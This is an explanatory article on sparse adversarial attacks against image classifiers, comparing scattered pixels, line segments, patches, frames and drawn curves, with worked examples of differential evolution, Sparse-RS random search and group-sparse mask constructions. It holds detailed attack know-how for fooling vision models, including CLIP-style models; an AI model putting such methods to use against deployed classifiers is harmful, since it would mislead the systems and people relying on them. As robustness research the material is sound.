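# Scattered pixels, lines and patches in black-box attacks on image classifiers: how the shape of a perturbation affects its success

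## What is a sparse adversarial image, and what can a black-box attacker do?

An image classifier is a program, now almost always a neural network, that takes a picture and scores every label on a list. A 224 by 224 colour image has 50,176 pixels. Each pixel has three channels (red, green and blue), with one number for each, so the network receives 150,528 numbers. Its raw scores, called logits, can take any value, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities that add up to one. Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan's *Simple Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* gives an example with four classes and the output (0.25, 0.1, 0.2, 0.45). The predicted label is the fourth class because 0.45 is the largest entry.

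An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a network returns a wrong label. The term comes from Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013). *Intriguing properties of neural networks* describes changes to photographs that were hard to see but made the network AlexNet label a whole column of them "ostrich". Random noise is much less effective. In the same paper, a network still classified 51% of handwritten digits correctly after noise with a standard deviation of 1 had made them barely readable, but it classified none correctly after tailored changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06.

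### Many small changes or a few large ones

A wrong label would be trivial if the altered picture no longer resembled the original, as *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) points out, so every attack has a limit on how much the picture may change. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) lists three common ways to measure the change. The l-infinity norm is the largest change to any single colour value. The l2 norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change. The l0 norm is the number of colour values that changed, regardless of how much each one changed.

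Under an l-infinity or l2 limit, an attacker typically changes every pixel a little. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) explains why this works, using a unit that multiplies each of n inputs by a weight and adds up the products. If the weights have average size m and the attacker shifts every input by ε in the direction that raises the sum, the sum grows by ε × m × n. The same tiny shift per input therefore has a larger effect on a larger image. In a demonstration on a photograph, ε was 0.007, about the smallest step an 8-bit image can store.

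Under an l0 limit, the attacker can change only a few pixels but can give them any colour. The table compares two changes to the same 224 by 224 image, with colour values scaled from 0 to 1.

| Measure | Every colour value moves by 1/255 | One black pixel turns white |
|---|---|---|
| Changed pixels (l0) | 50,176 | 1 |
| Euclidean length (l2) | 1.52 | 1.73 |
| Largest single change (l-infinity) | 0.004 | 1 |

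The l2 norm hardly tells the two apart, although one is a faint film over the whole picture and the other a single dot.

A sparse adversarial image is one in which the attacker has changed only a few pixels, up to a limit called the pixel budget, k. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2022), in *Sparse-RS*, also use "sparse" for square patches and frames along the image border, whereas Botocan, Meier and Dolamic (2024), in *Sparse vs Contiguous Adversarial Pixel Perturbations in Multimodal Models*, reserve it for pixels in any position. "Scattered" is a less ambiguous word for pixels that can lie anywhere.

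A pixel normally counts as changed if any of its three channels changes, but some attacks count each colour value separately. Croce and colleagues warn that results under the two counts are not directly comparable. For example, a budget of 50 pixels lets the attacker set 150 colour values, while 50 colour values might fit into 17 pixels.

### How one pixel became a research subject

Attacks that changed a limited number of inputs came before single-pixel attacks. *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2015) used the network's derivatives to rank input features by their influence and capped how many of them the attack could change. This requires access to the network's internals. Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan did not need that access, and on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, they changed about 0.5% of the pixels on average, which would be about 250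 pixels in a 224 by 224 image.

Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2017), in *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks*, changed only one pixel per image. Their preprint, published in a journal in 2019, reported that this changed the predicted label of roughly a quarter to a third of correctly classified images from CIFAR-10, a set of 32 by 32 pixel images in ten classes. They chose the pixel's position and colour with an evolutionary search that needed only the network's output probabilities.

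Su and colleagues had a practical and a geometric reason for so extreme a limit. Capping the number of changed pixels seemed a direct way to keep a manipulation inconspicuous. It also changes which images an attack can reach. An image with only three pixels, each a single number, is a point in three-dimensional space. Changing one pixel moves the point along one of three perpendicular lines, and changing two moves it within one of three planes. Few-pixel attacks therefore explore thin slices of the space of images, but go as far along them as the range of colours allows, while conventional attacks explore a small ball around the original. Su and colleagues concluded that an accumulation of many tiny changes might not be necessary to explain why networks are so sensitive. That seems right, though it doesn't refute the linear account of the all-pixel attacks. *Understanding the One-Pixel Attack*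 (2019) adds that a network vulnerable to one kind of attack is not necessarily vulnerable to the other.

*Density Feedback Control for Transferability of Generative Sparse Adversarial Attacks* (2026) describes how sparse attacks developed from single pixels to lines and curves in 2019, patches in 2020 and rearranged pixels in 2023.

The share of an image that one pixel covers depends on the image's size. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 = 1,024 pixels, so one pixel is 0.098% of its area, as Su and colleagues report. In a 224 × 224 image, one pixel is 0.002%. Botocan and colleagues, whose experiment compares different shapes side by side, give 10.24% for CIFAR-10, which is about a hundred times too high and probably a slip from the number 1,024. One pixel is still a much larger share of a CIFAR-10 image than of a 224 × 224 image, but the ratio is 49 to 1 rather than the more than 5,000 to 1 that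 their figures imply. Sixteen pixels, the largest budget in their experiment, cover 0.032% of a 224 × 224 image, about a third of the share that one pixel covers in CIFAR-10.

### What the attacker wants and what the attacker sees

An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier gives any wrong label, while a targeted attack must produce a wrong label that the attacker chose beforehand. Targeted attacks are harder because every targeted success would also count as an untargeted one. The added difficulty depends on the pair of labels. Su and colleagues found it much easier to get a cat classified as a dog than as an automobile. *STROKE* (Gupta, Pandya and colleagues, 2026), an attack that draws thin rectangles on the image, deals with this variation by picking a random target for each image.

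Attackers also differ in what they know. A white-box attacker has the network's weights and can compute gradients, which measure how the output would respond to a small change in each input value. A score-based black-box attacker submits images and reads the probabilities or scores the network returns. A label-only attacker (also called "decision-based" or "hard-label") sees only the predicted label.

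A score-based attacker can learn more from a query than a label-only attacker. If changing a pixel lowers the probability of the correct label from 0.9 to 0.5 and that label remains the top prediction, a score-based attacker knows that the pixel is promising, while a label-only attacker learns only that the attempt failed. Score-based attacks do not always need the full list of probabilities; Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan, for example, used the probability of one class and the ranking of the top labels. An attacker can also train or borrow a similar network as a substitute, attack it with gradients and hope that the result also fools the target.

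With few-pixel budgets, more access to the model often doesn't make an attack stronger. A gradient describes the effect of a small step, and setting a pixel to an arbitrary colour is a large one. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) describes the current standard test for few-pixel robustness as an ensemble of two white-box attacks and one score-based attack, and compares their performance. On two CIFAR-10 models whose training had included sparse attacks, the white-box method left 75 to 84% of the images unbroken, while the score-based one left only 35 to 61%. On an ImageNet transformer the order reversed, with 30.5% unbroken for the white-box method and 40.3% for the score-based one.

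Each query a black-box attacker makes, meaning each image submitted to the model, takes time, may cost money and may run into a rate limit, as Gupta and colleagues note. Experiments therefore fix a query budget, the largest number of images the attacker may submit for one attack. Croce and colleagues allow 10,000 in their main comparison. Botocan and colleagues allow 30,000, in 100 rounds of 300 candidates. A success rate is hard to interpret without its query budget, because extending a search can raise the rate but not lower it.

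### The attack as an optimisation problem

Write x for the original image, y for its correct label, δ for the change and p(c, x) for the probability that the model gives to class c on image x. The untargeted attack with a budget of k pixels is then

> maximise over δ:  [ max over c ≠ y of p(c, x + δ) ] − p(y, x + δ)
>
> subject to:  δ changes at most k pixels, and every colour value of x + δ stays in its permitted range.

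The attacker tries to maximise the margin, which is the probability of the most likely wrong class minus that of the original class. The attack succeeds when the margin rises above zero. In the four-class example, where the fourth class is correct, the margin starts at 0.25 − 0.45 = −0.20. For a targeted attack, the margin is the target class's probability minus the largest probability among all other classes.

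Botocan and colleagues use these two margins. In the untargeted case, Croce and colleagues minimise the lead of the correct class, which is the same problem with the sign reversed and scores in place of probabilities. Gupta and colleagues instead minimise the probability of the original class, as Su and colleagues did on ImageNet. There, the winning wrong label had an average probability of only 23%, which can be enough when the rest is spread across a thousand classes.

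The sparsity constraint makes the attack difficult because the attacker has to choose which pixels to change as well as what colours to give them. The choice of pixels is discrete, so methods that improve a solution by small continuous steps are of little use for making it.

### Counting successes

The success rate is the share of images, among those the model initially classifies correctly, for which the attack reaches its goal. Robust accuracy is the share of all test images that the model still classifies correctly under attack, and robust error is the remainder. The difference between success rate and robust error can be large. Suppose a model labels 80 of 100 test images correctly and an attack overturns 60 of those 80. The success rate is 60/80 = 75%. Robust accuracy is 20%, so robust error is 80%, which includes the 20 images that the model misclassified before the attack.

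The gap between success rate and robust error is wider for less accurate classifiers. Among the models that Botocan and colleagues tested, ResNet-50 labels 80.87% of ImageNet test images correctly and GroupViT labels 31.87% correctly. An attack with a 50% success rate on both would produce a robust error of about 60% on ResNet-50 and 84% on GroupViT. Croce and colleagues report success rate when they compare the speed of black-box attacks and robust error when they include white-box attacks, so the two sets of figures are not directly comparable.

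Botocan and colleagues report success rates on 100 correctly classified images, drawn separately for each model. They test every shape on the same images within a model, which makes comparisons between shapes fairly reliable. Comparisons between models involve different sets of images, and a success rate near 50% on 100 images has a standard error of five percentage points.

All these figures also depend on the attack. A search can fail even when a successful change exists, so measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true value.

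### Kernels, tokens and captions

A convolutional neural network (CNN) slides small grids of weights, called kernels, over the image. At each position, a 3 by 3 kernel multiplies the values of a pixel and its eight neighbours, in all three channels, by 27 weights and adds up the products. The kernel usually moves one pixel at a time, and its weights stay the same. VGG16, one of the networks that Su and colleagues attacked, has 64 kernels in its first layer. Later layers do the same to the output of earlier ones, and pooling layers in between shrink the grid, for instance by keeping only the largest number in each 2 by 2 block. A single changed pixel in the interior of the image affects 9 positions after one 3 by 3 layer and up to 25 after two.

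The vision transformer in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) uses the transformer, the architecture behind language models, but takes pieces of an image as input instead of words. The model cuts the image into fixed squares, flattens each into a list of numbers and converts the list into a vector, called a token. Squares of 16 by 16 pixels divide a 224 by 224 image into 14 × 14 = 196 tokens. Layers of self-attention then recompute each token as a weighted mixture of all the tokens, so opposite corners of the image can influence each other from the first layer on. *Neural World Models for Computer Vision* (2023) notes that this design lacks assumptions built into convolution, such as that a shifted object should produce a shifted response. Vision transformers were a few percentage points less accurate than similar CNNs when trained on ImageNet alone,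 but caught up when trained on much larger datasets.

The third kind of system classifies images by matching them with text. CLIP, the best-known example, has one network that turns images into vectors and another that does the same for captions, and it is trained to place matching pairs close together. To use CLIP as a classifier, one writes a caption for each label, such as "a photo of a dog", and picks the caption whose vector is closest to the image's. This is called zero-shot classification because the model needs no training on those particular labels. A softmax over the similarity scores gives each label a probability, so score-based attacks can be used as before, with the attacker changing only the image.

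Botocan and colleagues attacked four models of this kind and two ordinary classifiers. Three of the four, CLIP, AltCLIP and GroupViT, process the image with a vision transformer. The fourth, ALIGN, uses a CNN with 3 by 3 kernels. ALIGN takes larger images, 289 by 289 pixels, so a budget of 16 pixels covers 0.019% of its input, compared with 0.032% for the others.

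## Which shapes are compared, and how many perturbations does each allow?

To separate the choice of pixels from the choice of colours, Jere, Rossi and colleagues (2019), in *Scratch that! An Evolution-based Adversarial Attack against Neural Networks*, use a mask m. The mask is a grid as large as the image, with a 1 for every pixel the attacker overwrites and a 0 for every other pixel. With x for the original image and c for the new colours, the altered image is

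> x′ = (1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ c

where ⊙ multiplies matching entries. A shape is a rule about which masks the attacker may use. It leaves the colours free, although some attacks restrict those as well.

*Adversarial Scratches* (Giulivi, Jere et al., 2022) treats shape as one of four properties of an attack, along with the attacker's access to the model, the norm that limits the change, and whether the attack is targeted. An experiment on shape alone has to hold the other three fixed, as well as the number of pixels changed.

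### Scattered pixels, segments and patches

A scattered perturbation may use any mask with at most k ones. In the experiment by Botocan and colleagues, a single starting pixel determines each of the other masks, so the attacker chooses one position instead of k. In the table, columns are numbered from the left and rows from the top, and the starting pixel is at column a and row b.

| Shape | Starting pixel | Changed pixels |
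|---|---|---|
| Row segment | leftmost | (a + t, b) for t from 0 to k − 1 |
| Column segment | topmost | (a, b + t) for t from 0 to k − 1 |
| Diagonal | topmost | (a + t, b + t) for t from 0 to k − 1 |
| Anti-diagonal | lowest | (a + t, b − t) for t from 0 to k − 1 |
| Square patch | upper left corner | (a + s, b + t) for s and t from 0 to √k − 1 |

Every pixel in these shapes has its own colour. Neighbouring pixels share an edge in a segment but only a corner on a diagonal, so a diagonal is contiguous in a looser sense. A patch can contain exactly k pixels only if k is a perfect square, as all the budgets in this experiment (4, 9 and 16) are. Botocan and colleagues chose the shapes to vary how the changed pixels are distributed across a vision transformer's tokens.

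### Whole rows, frames and drawn curves

"Row attack" has two meanings in this literature. Botocan and colleagues use "row" for a segment of k adjacent pixels, where k is at most 16. Zhong and Liu (2024), in *Sparse-PGD*, use it for a full row of the image. A full row of a 224 by 224 image has 224 pixels, 14 times as many as the longest segment, so the success rate of one kind of row attack doesn't indicate the success rate of the other.

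Patches vary even more in size. Croce and colleagues use patches of 20 by 20 pixels (400 in total) for untargeted attacks and 40 by 40 (1,600) for targeted ones. They also test frames, whose position is fixed, so the attacker chooses only the colours. A frame w pixels wide around the edge of an n by n image has 4w(n − w) pixels, so in a 224 by 224 image a two-pixel frame has 1,776 and a three-pixel frame 2,652. They print 1,176 for the two-pixel frame, which is probably a misprint, since that would be 2.3% of the image and they put their frames at 3 to 5%.

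Drawn lines and curves need a few more numbers. Jere and colleagues call them scratches. A straight scratch has two end points, and a curved one is a Bézier curve, a standard tool of computer graphics, with three control points. Giulivi and colleagues use the simplest version:

> B(t) = (1 − t)² P₀ + 2(1 − t)t P₁ + t² P₂, for t from 0 to 1

The curve starts at P₀, ends at P₂ and bends towards P₁ without reaching it. With P₀ = (0, 0), P₁ = (10, 20) and P₂ = (20, 0), its midpoint is (10, 10). Jere and colleagues add a weight between 0 and 7 that sets how strongly the curve bends towards P₁. In this example, a weight of 0 gives a straight line, 1 leaves the curve unchanged, and 7 moves the midpoint to (10, 17.5). The mask consists of the pixels under the curve.

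Scratches are often more restricted in colour than segments. Giulivi and colleagues give each whole scratch one of eight colours, in which every channel is either zero or at its maximum. But a person could draw a scratch on a real object with a marker or a spray can, whereas many separate dots would have to be placed at exact distances from one another. *Adversarial Doodles* (2023) describes curves, optimised with gradients, that still fooled ResNet-50 and a vision transformer after people had copied them by hand.

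The number of pixels in a scratch depends on where its control points lie. Giulivi and colleagues cap this number, for instance at 50. Jere and colleagues report the share of the image covered. On CIFAR-10, a single curve covered 4.13% of the image (about 42 pixels) and a single straight line covered 2.64% (about 27 pixels). The curves had a somewhat higher success rate, but they also covered about one and a half times as many pixels, so it is hard to attribute the difference to their shape.

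### Counting the placements

In a 224 by 224 image, a horizontal segment of 16 pixels fits in 209 positions in each row, which gives 224 × 209 = 46,816 placements. A 16-pixel diagonal has 209 × 209 = 43,681 placements, and a 4 by 4 patch has 221 × 221 = 48,841. For scattered pixels, the count is the number of ways to choose k pixels from the image's 50,176.

| Placements in a 224 × 224 image | 4 pixels | 9 pixels | 16 pixels |
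|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered | 2.6 × 10¹⁷ | 5.6 × 10³⁶ | 7.7 × 10⁶¹ |
| Row segments (and as many column segments) | 49,504 | 48,384 | 46,816 |
| Diagonals in one direction | 48,841 | 46,656 | 43,681 |
| Square patches | 49,729 | 49,284 | 48,841 |

A larger budget greatly increases the number of scattered placements but slightly reduces the number of contiguous ones, because a longer shape fits in fewer positions. The contiguous shapes all have nearly the same number of positions, so if one is much more successful than another, that number can't be the reason.

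Colours add far more possibilities than positions do. Sixteen pixels have 48 colour values with 256 levels each, which allows about 3.9 × 10¹¹⁵ colourings, whatever the shape. Multiplying by the number of placements gives roughly 1.8 × 10¹²⁰ perturbations for a row segment and 3.0 × 10¹⁷⁷ for scattered pixels, too many for an attacker to try them all in either case. The scratches of Giulivi and colleagues instead have many possible positions and few colours. If the coordinates of the three control points take whole values, there are at most 1.3 × 10¹⁴ curves, and with eight colours about 10¹⁵ perturbations.

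### Every row segment is also a scattered set

A scattered attack on 16 pixels may use any set of 16 pixels, including one that forms a row segment, column, diagonal or patch. So if perturbing one of these shapes changes an image's label, a scattered attack can make the same perturbation. An attacker who always finds a successful perturbation when one exists therefore does at least as well with scattered pixels as with any contiguous shape of the same size.

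The guarantee applies to each image separately, so it is stronger than a comparison of averages. Suppose that row segments can break 60 of 100 images and patches 55, and that 40 images belong to both groups. Scattered pixels can then break at least 60 + 55 − 40 = 75 images. Giulivi and colleagues point to the same asymmetry when they call it unfair to compare shapes suited to physical objects with free pixels, which have "a much larger attack surface".

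Contiguous shapes of equal size have no such ordering, since row segments, patches and diagonals are not special cases of one another. But a 4 by 4 patch can contain any row segment, column segment or diagonal of four pixels, and the attacker can leave the other 12 pixels unchanged. With perfect search, attacking the patch therefore works at least as well as attacking any of these smaller shapes.

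The argument holds only when the pixel counts are equal. It can't be used to rank the 50 scattered pixels against the 400-pixel patches that Croce and colleagues test, because the patch attacker can change eight times as many pixels, while the scattered attacker can place each pixel anywhere.

The number of perturbations a shape allows also doesn't show how hard a successful one is to find. For an attacker who guesses at random, that depends on the share of perturbations that work. If one in a thousand works for both shapes, both searches take about a thousand guesses on average, however many perturbations each shape allows. A scattered search can therefore succeed after trying only a tiny fraction of the possible placements. With 30,000 queries, the budget in Botocan and colleagues' experiment, an attacker could visit 64% of all 16-pixel row segments once, but only about 4 in 10⁵⁸ of the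 scattered placements. A scattered attacker can also replace one pixel at a time and keep the useful ones, while moving a segment usually puts every colour in it over a different part of the image.

When a contiguous shape beats scattered pixels with the same budget, the search over scattered pixels must have missed existing solutions. Botocan and colleagues report such a result for patches on ALIGN.

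### Counting groups instead of pixels

The l0 norm is the same for a 16-pixel patch as for 16 scattered pixels. Zhong and Liu distinguish them with the group l0 norm. They start from a list of pixel groups, which may overlap, such as all rows or all 4 by 4 patches. The group l0 norm of a perturbation is the smallest number of these groups that together cover every changed pixel. The following counts for 16 changed pixels show how the result depends on the list.

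| 16 changed pixels | Full rows needed | Full columns needed | 4 × 4 patches needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row segment | 1 | 16 | 4 |
| Column segment | 16 | 1 | 4 |
| Diagonal | 16 | 16 | 4 |
| 4 × 4 patch | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Scattered, far apart | 16 | 16 | 16 |

If each group is a single pixel, the group l0 norm is the ordinary l0 norm again, and the attack is a scattered one.

Sparse-PGD, Zhong and Liu's attack, limits the number of groups. It is a white-box attack, but its way of building masks would serve any attacker. It has a second, smaller mask v with one entry for each group, and a 1 in v means that the attacker has chosen that group. For rows the translation into pixels is simple, because each entry of v fills a whole row of the pixel mask m. For patches of r by r pixels in an image of height h and width w, v has (h − r + 1) × (w − r + 1) entries, one for each possible upper left corner.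 The pixel mask is then

> m = min( TConv(v, K), 1 )

K is a small grid containing the desired pattern, in this case an r by r block of ones. TConv is a transposed convolution, which places a copy of K on the image at every 1 in v and adds the copies together where they overlap.

A 4 by 4 image with 2 by 2 patches is small enough to work through. The mask v is 3 by 3, and the attacker chooses the three patches along the top edge:

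```
chosen groups v      sum of the stamps      pixel mask m

    1 1 1                1 2 2 1               1 1 1 1
    0 0 0                1 2 2 1               1 1 1 1
    0 0 0                0 0 0 0               0 0 0 0
                         0 0 0 0               0 0 0 0
```

The middle patch overlaps both neighbours, so the sum contains 2s. Clipping (taking the minimum with 1) turns these into 1s, since a pixel either can be changed or can't. The attacker has used three groups but can change only eight pixels, whereas three non-overlapping patches would have allowed twelve.

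Other patterns only require a different K. Zhong and Liu mention hearts, stars and letters, and a K with a single entry gives scattered pixels. The shapes used by Botocan and colleagues also fit this scheme. If K is a 1 × 16 row of ones, it produces row segments, and v has 224 × 209 entries, one for each of the 46,816 placements counted above. Limiting v to a single 1 gives exactly their row attack.

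### Why overlapping patches spoil the count

In the small example, the patches on the left and right already cover all eight pixels. If the attacker changes all eight, the group l0 norm is two, although the attacker chose three groups. Finding the smallest cover is difficult in general, so Zhong and Liu replace it with a count that is easy to obtain, the number of chosen groups that contain at least one changed pixel. They prove that

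> Ω₀(δ) ≤ Ω₀′(δ, v) ≤ ‖v‖₀

where Ω₀ is the true group l0 norm of the perturbation δ, Ω₀′ is the approximate count and ‖v‖₀ is the number of 1s in v. The first inequality holds because the groups in the approximate count do cover every changed pixel, and no cover can have fewer groups than the smallest one. The second holds because the approximate count includes only chosen groups. All three numbers can differ. If the attacker in the example also chooses a patch at the bottom of the image but leaves its pixels unchanged, they are 2, 3 and 4.

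The true and approximate counts differ because shapes can overlap, so they are equal for full rows and for full columns, which never overlap among themselves. Zhong and Liu measured the difference for 3 by 3 patches on CIFAR-10, using both random and adversarial perturbations against a standard network. With fewer than five patches, the true count was on average more than 95% of the approximate one. Five separate patches of this size already cover 45 pixels, so the approximation seems harmless for the budgets in use. Overlapping patches also usually wastes part of the attacker's budget.

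### A penalty on every window touched

*A Versatile Framework for Designing Group-Sparse Adversarial Attacks* (Heshmati, Soleimani Roudi and colleagues, 2025) presents ATOS, a white-box attack that deliberately uses overlapping groups of pixels. ATOS slides a window of n by n pixels across the image in steps of s pixels, and the pixels in the window at each position form a group. Neighbouring groups overlap when s is smaller than n, as in the paper's settings for CIFAR-10 (n = 4, s = 1) and ImageNet (n = 16, s = 2).

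ATOS adds a penalty to the quantity it minimises instead of setting a limit on the number of groups. For each window, it squares the changes to all colour values inside, adds the squares to get a total E, and charges

> 1 − exp( −E / 2σ² )

An unchanged window has a penalty of 0. As σ shrinks towards zero, the penalty for a window with any change approaches 1. If one colour value in a window moves by 0.1, for example, the penalty is 0.005 at σ = 1 but almost exactly 1 at σ = 0.01. The attack starts with a large σ, where the penalty is smooth and convex, so that the search can follow gradients. In most of the experiments, the attack then halves σ after every 200 steps.

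In the limit, the penalty counts every window that contains a changed pixel, whereas the group l0 norm counts the fewest windows needed to cover all changed pixels. With 4 by 4 windows and steps of one pixel, a single changed pixel away from the border lies in 16 windows, so its penalty is 16 and its group l0 norm is 1. The penalty is 7 × 7 = 49 for a 4 by 4 patch, 19 × 4 = 76 for a 16-pixel row segment, 121 for a 16-pixel diagonal and 256 for 16 isolated pixels. The group l0 norms of the same perturbations are 1, 4, 4 and 16, so the row segment and the diagonal have the same norm, but the row segment has a lower penalty in ATOS. ATOS thus favors compact regions without prescribing their outline.

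The penalty also changes what an experiment can measure. Botocan and colleagues fix the number of pixels and measure how often the attack succeeds. Heshmati and colleagues relax their settings until the attack succeeds on every image, then measure how many pixels and groups it took. They count groups using 8 by 8 windows at steps of one pixel, so a single changed pixel can count as 64 groups, and their group counts are not numbers of separate patches.

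### Equal numbers of groups are not equal numbers of pixels

The number of pixels an attack can change with a budget of one group depends on the group's shape. In a 32 by 32 image, one column has 32 pixels and one 3 by 3 patch has nine. An attack limited to one column could easily succeed more often than an attack limited to one patch just because it changes more than three times as many pixels.

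Zhong and Liu choose their group budgets so that the pixel counts are roughly equal. The counts are much closer on large images than on small ones.

| Budget | 32 × 32 images (CIFAR-10) | 224 × 224 images (ImageNet-100, a subset with 100 classes) |
|---|---|---|
| Scattered pixels | 20 | 200 |
| One full row | 32 | 224 |
| Two patches | 18 (3 × 3 each) | 200 (10 × 10 each) |
| One patch | 25 (5 × 5) | 196 (14 × 14) |

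On CIFAR-10, the row attacker may change 60% more pixels than the scattered attacker, so the nesting argument does not apply, and either attacker could succeed more often even with perfect search. The argument does apply to the two small patches, whose 18 pixels fit within the scattered budget of 20. On the larger images, it applies to both patch attacks but not to the full row, which exceeds the scattered budget by 12%.

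## How does an attacker search for a perturbation without seeing inside the model?

The simplest black-box search tries random positions and colours until the label changes, without using the model's scores. Botocan and colleagues run this search as a baseline for every shape they test, with as many queries as their main attack. More efficient searches build on the attempts that improve the margin.

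### Differential evolution

The main attack of Botocan and colleagues uses differential evolution, the kind of evolutionary search that Su and colleagues had used for single pixels. It works on a population of candidate perturbations, each written as a list of numbers. Each pixel takes five numbers, for its column, row, red, green and blue.

The search starts from 300 random candidates. All pixel positions are equally likely, and colour values come from a normal distribution with a mean of 128 and a standard deviation of 127. Nearly a third of these values fall outside the permitted range of 0 to 255 and need correcting. If the correction moves them to the nearest limit, about two thirds of the perturbed pixels start with at least one colour channel at 0 or 255.

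In every round, the search builds 300 new candidates by mutation:

> new candidate = best candidate + 0.55 × (candidate A − candidate B)

A and B are random members of the population. Suppose the best one-pixel candidate is (100, 60, 255, 0, 40), A is (80, 150, 200, 90, 10) and B is (40, 50, 100, 190, 110). Then A − B is (40, 100, 100, −100, −100), and 0.55 times that is (22, 55, 55, −55, −55). Adding this to the best candidate gives the new candidate, (122, 115, 310, −55, −15). Clipping the colours to their range makes it a pure red pixel at column 122 and row 115.

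The difference between A and B sets the size of the step. At first the candidates are spread across the image, and in a 224 by 224 image the mutation moves a pixel by about 41 columns and 41 rows on average. Later the surviving candidates are more alike, so the steps are smaller.

Crossover then overwrites part of each new candidate with numbers from an old one. As Botocan and colleagues print the procedure, copying starts at a random place in the list and continues with a probability of 0.8 at each number, which replaces about four numbers on average. In a list of 80 numbers, the other 76 or so come from the mutation, so old candidates contribute little at this step.

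Finally, the attacker queries the model with the 300 new candidates, ranks all 600, old and new, by their margin, and keeps the best 300. Classical differential evolution compares each new candidate only with the old one it would replace. Ranking them all together promotes strong candidates faster but also reduces the population's variety faster. The search runs for up to a hundred rounds. A targeted attack works the same way but uses the other margin.

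### Eighty numbers or fifty

A list for k scattered pixels needs 5k numbers, two for each pixel's position and three for its colour. A segment, diagonal or patch needs only 2 + 3k, because the list gives the position of the starting pixel alone. Scattered pixels therefore need 20 numbers for 4 pixels, 45 for 9 and 80 for 16, while the other shapes need 14, 29 and 50.

The order of the pixels in the scattered list is arbitrary. Swapping the first and second pixel changes the list but not the image, so about 2 × 10¹³ different lists describe the same 16 scattered pixels. The order still affects the mutation, which subtracts the third pixel of one candidate from the third pixel of another, even though the two may be unrelated. In a patch, the third colour always belongs to the same place in the shape.

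The mutation also changes all the positions in a scattered list at once. If 5 of the 16 pixels in the best candidate account for most of the attack's effect, the next candidates will usually move all five, at least until the population has converged. The search therefore makes little use of a scattered attacker's freedom to replace one pixel at a time. This probably handicaps scattered pixels more than patches, especially at larger budgets, but Botocan and colleagues did not test this.

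They also use the same mutation rate, crossover rate and population size for every shape, and leave the search for better settings for contiguous shapes to future work. Some shapes may do poorly in their experiment partly because these settings don't suit them.

### Random search

Sparse-RS, the attack by Croce and colleagues, works on a single perturbation instead of a population. It stores a set of locations and their colours. At each step it randomly changes some of the locations, colours or both, queries the model once and keeps the change only if the loss (in untargeted attacks, the lead of the correct class) falls. The changes are large at first and become smaller as the attack uses up its queries.

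Random search only requires a way to draw permitted perturbations, which is easy for every shape. The discrete choice of pixels therefore doesn't hamper it as it does gradient-based methods.

Random search also makes decisions more often. With 30,000 queries, differential evolution makes 100 rounds of decisions, each based on 300 queries, while random search makes a decision after every query. Random search takes longer, though, because its steps must run one after another, whereas a population of 300 can go through the model in one batch. Neither Croce and colleagues nor Botocan and colleagues compare the two methods on the same images.

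Sparse-RS always changes as many pixels as it is allowed to, and it sets each channel of a new colour to its minimum or maximum. This leaves eight colours per pixel (black, white, red, green, blue, yellow, cyan and magenta) instead of 16.7 million, so 16 pixels have only 2.8 × 10¹⁴ possible colourings. In a linear model this restriction loses nothing, because the most damaging value of a channel is always at one end of its range. In a deep network it relies on the assumption that larger changes work faster. *GreedyPixel* (Wang, Chang and colleagues, 2025) provides some indirect support for this assumption. In 1,000 adversarial images from a standard attack that may change every pixel slightly, about 70% of the changes were as large as the attack allowed.

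### Moving pixels, patches and frames

The general scheme is the same for all shapes, but what counts as a small change differs.

| | Scattered pixels (l0-RS) | Square patch (Patch-RS) | Frame (Frame-RS) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | k random pixels in extreme colours | 1,000 random coloured squares piled up on black | Random extreme colours |
| Change of location | Swaps some pixels for others | Shifts the whole patch | None |
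| Change of colour | New pixels get random colours | Recolours a square inside the patch | Recolours the part of the frame under a random square |
| What shrinks | Number of pixels swapped | Length of the shift and size of the square | Size of the square |

To swap a pixel, l0-RS restores its original colour and perturbs a new pixel elsewhere. All other perturbed pixels keep their positions and colours. With a budget of 50 pixels and 10,000 queries, the untargeted attack swaps seven or eight pixels per step at the beginning, about four after 50 queries and only one from query 4,000 on. With 16 pixels, the same schedule would reach single swaps after 50 queries. l0-RS can therefore preserve the useful part of a scattered perturbation while it searches for improvements to the rest, which is hard for differential evolution.

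The schedule affects the attack's speed more than its success rate, as long as the steps don't stay large. Croce and colleagues tried versions that swap a constant share of the pixels. Small shares succeeded about as often as the shrinking schedule but took more queries on a typical image, while large shares succeeded much less often. In the extreme case, swapping every pixel at every step amounts to random guessing.

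Patch-RS alternates between moving the patch and changing its colours, because a patch can't lose one pixel and gain another somewhere else. In untargeted attacks, it changes the colours four times before each move. A move shifts the patch, with its colours, by a random distance. In a 224 by 224 image, this distance can be up to 168 pixels in each direction at the start, and the limit falls steadily to zero. A colour change picks a square inside the patch and gives it a single colour. For a patch of 20 by 20 pixels, these squares start about 13 pixels wide and shrink to single pixels. Towards the end, the search changes only one colour channel at a time.

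Each step changes either the location or the colours, so the attacker learns which of them helped. Differential evolution changes both in nearly every candidate, so good colours in a bad position can look no better than bad colours in a good one.

A frame can't move, but Frame-RS needs its own way of changing the colours, because a square that fits inside a frame two pixels wide can't be larger than 2 by 2. Croce and colleagues therefore let the square extend beyond the frame, recolouring only the overlap, which may be a short strip along one side or an L at a corner.

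### The expected number of queries in a linear model

Croce and colleagues also analyse how many queries l0-RS should need in a much simpler setting, a linear model with d inputs that are each either 0 or 1. Flipping an input changes the score of the correct class by a fixed amount, regardless of which other inputs the attacker flips. With a budget of k flips, the best attack flips the k inputs that lower the score the most. An attacker who can see the weights can pick these inputs immediately, while one who can't see them could measure every input separately, which takes about d queries.

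Often the attacker doesn't need the very best k inputs. Croce and colleagues therefore ask how long l0-RS takes, swapping one input per query, until all k chosen inputs are among the m most damaging ones. Their Proposition 4.1 gives the expected number of queries:

> E = (d − k) × k × [ sum over i from 0 to k − 1 of 1 / ((k − i)(m − i)) ]
>
> E < (d − k) × k × (ln k + 2) / (m − k)

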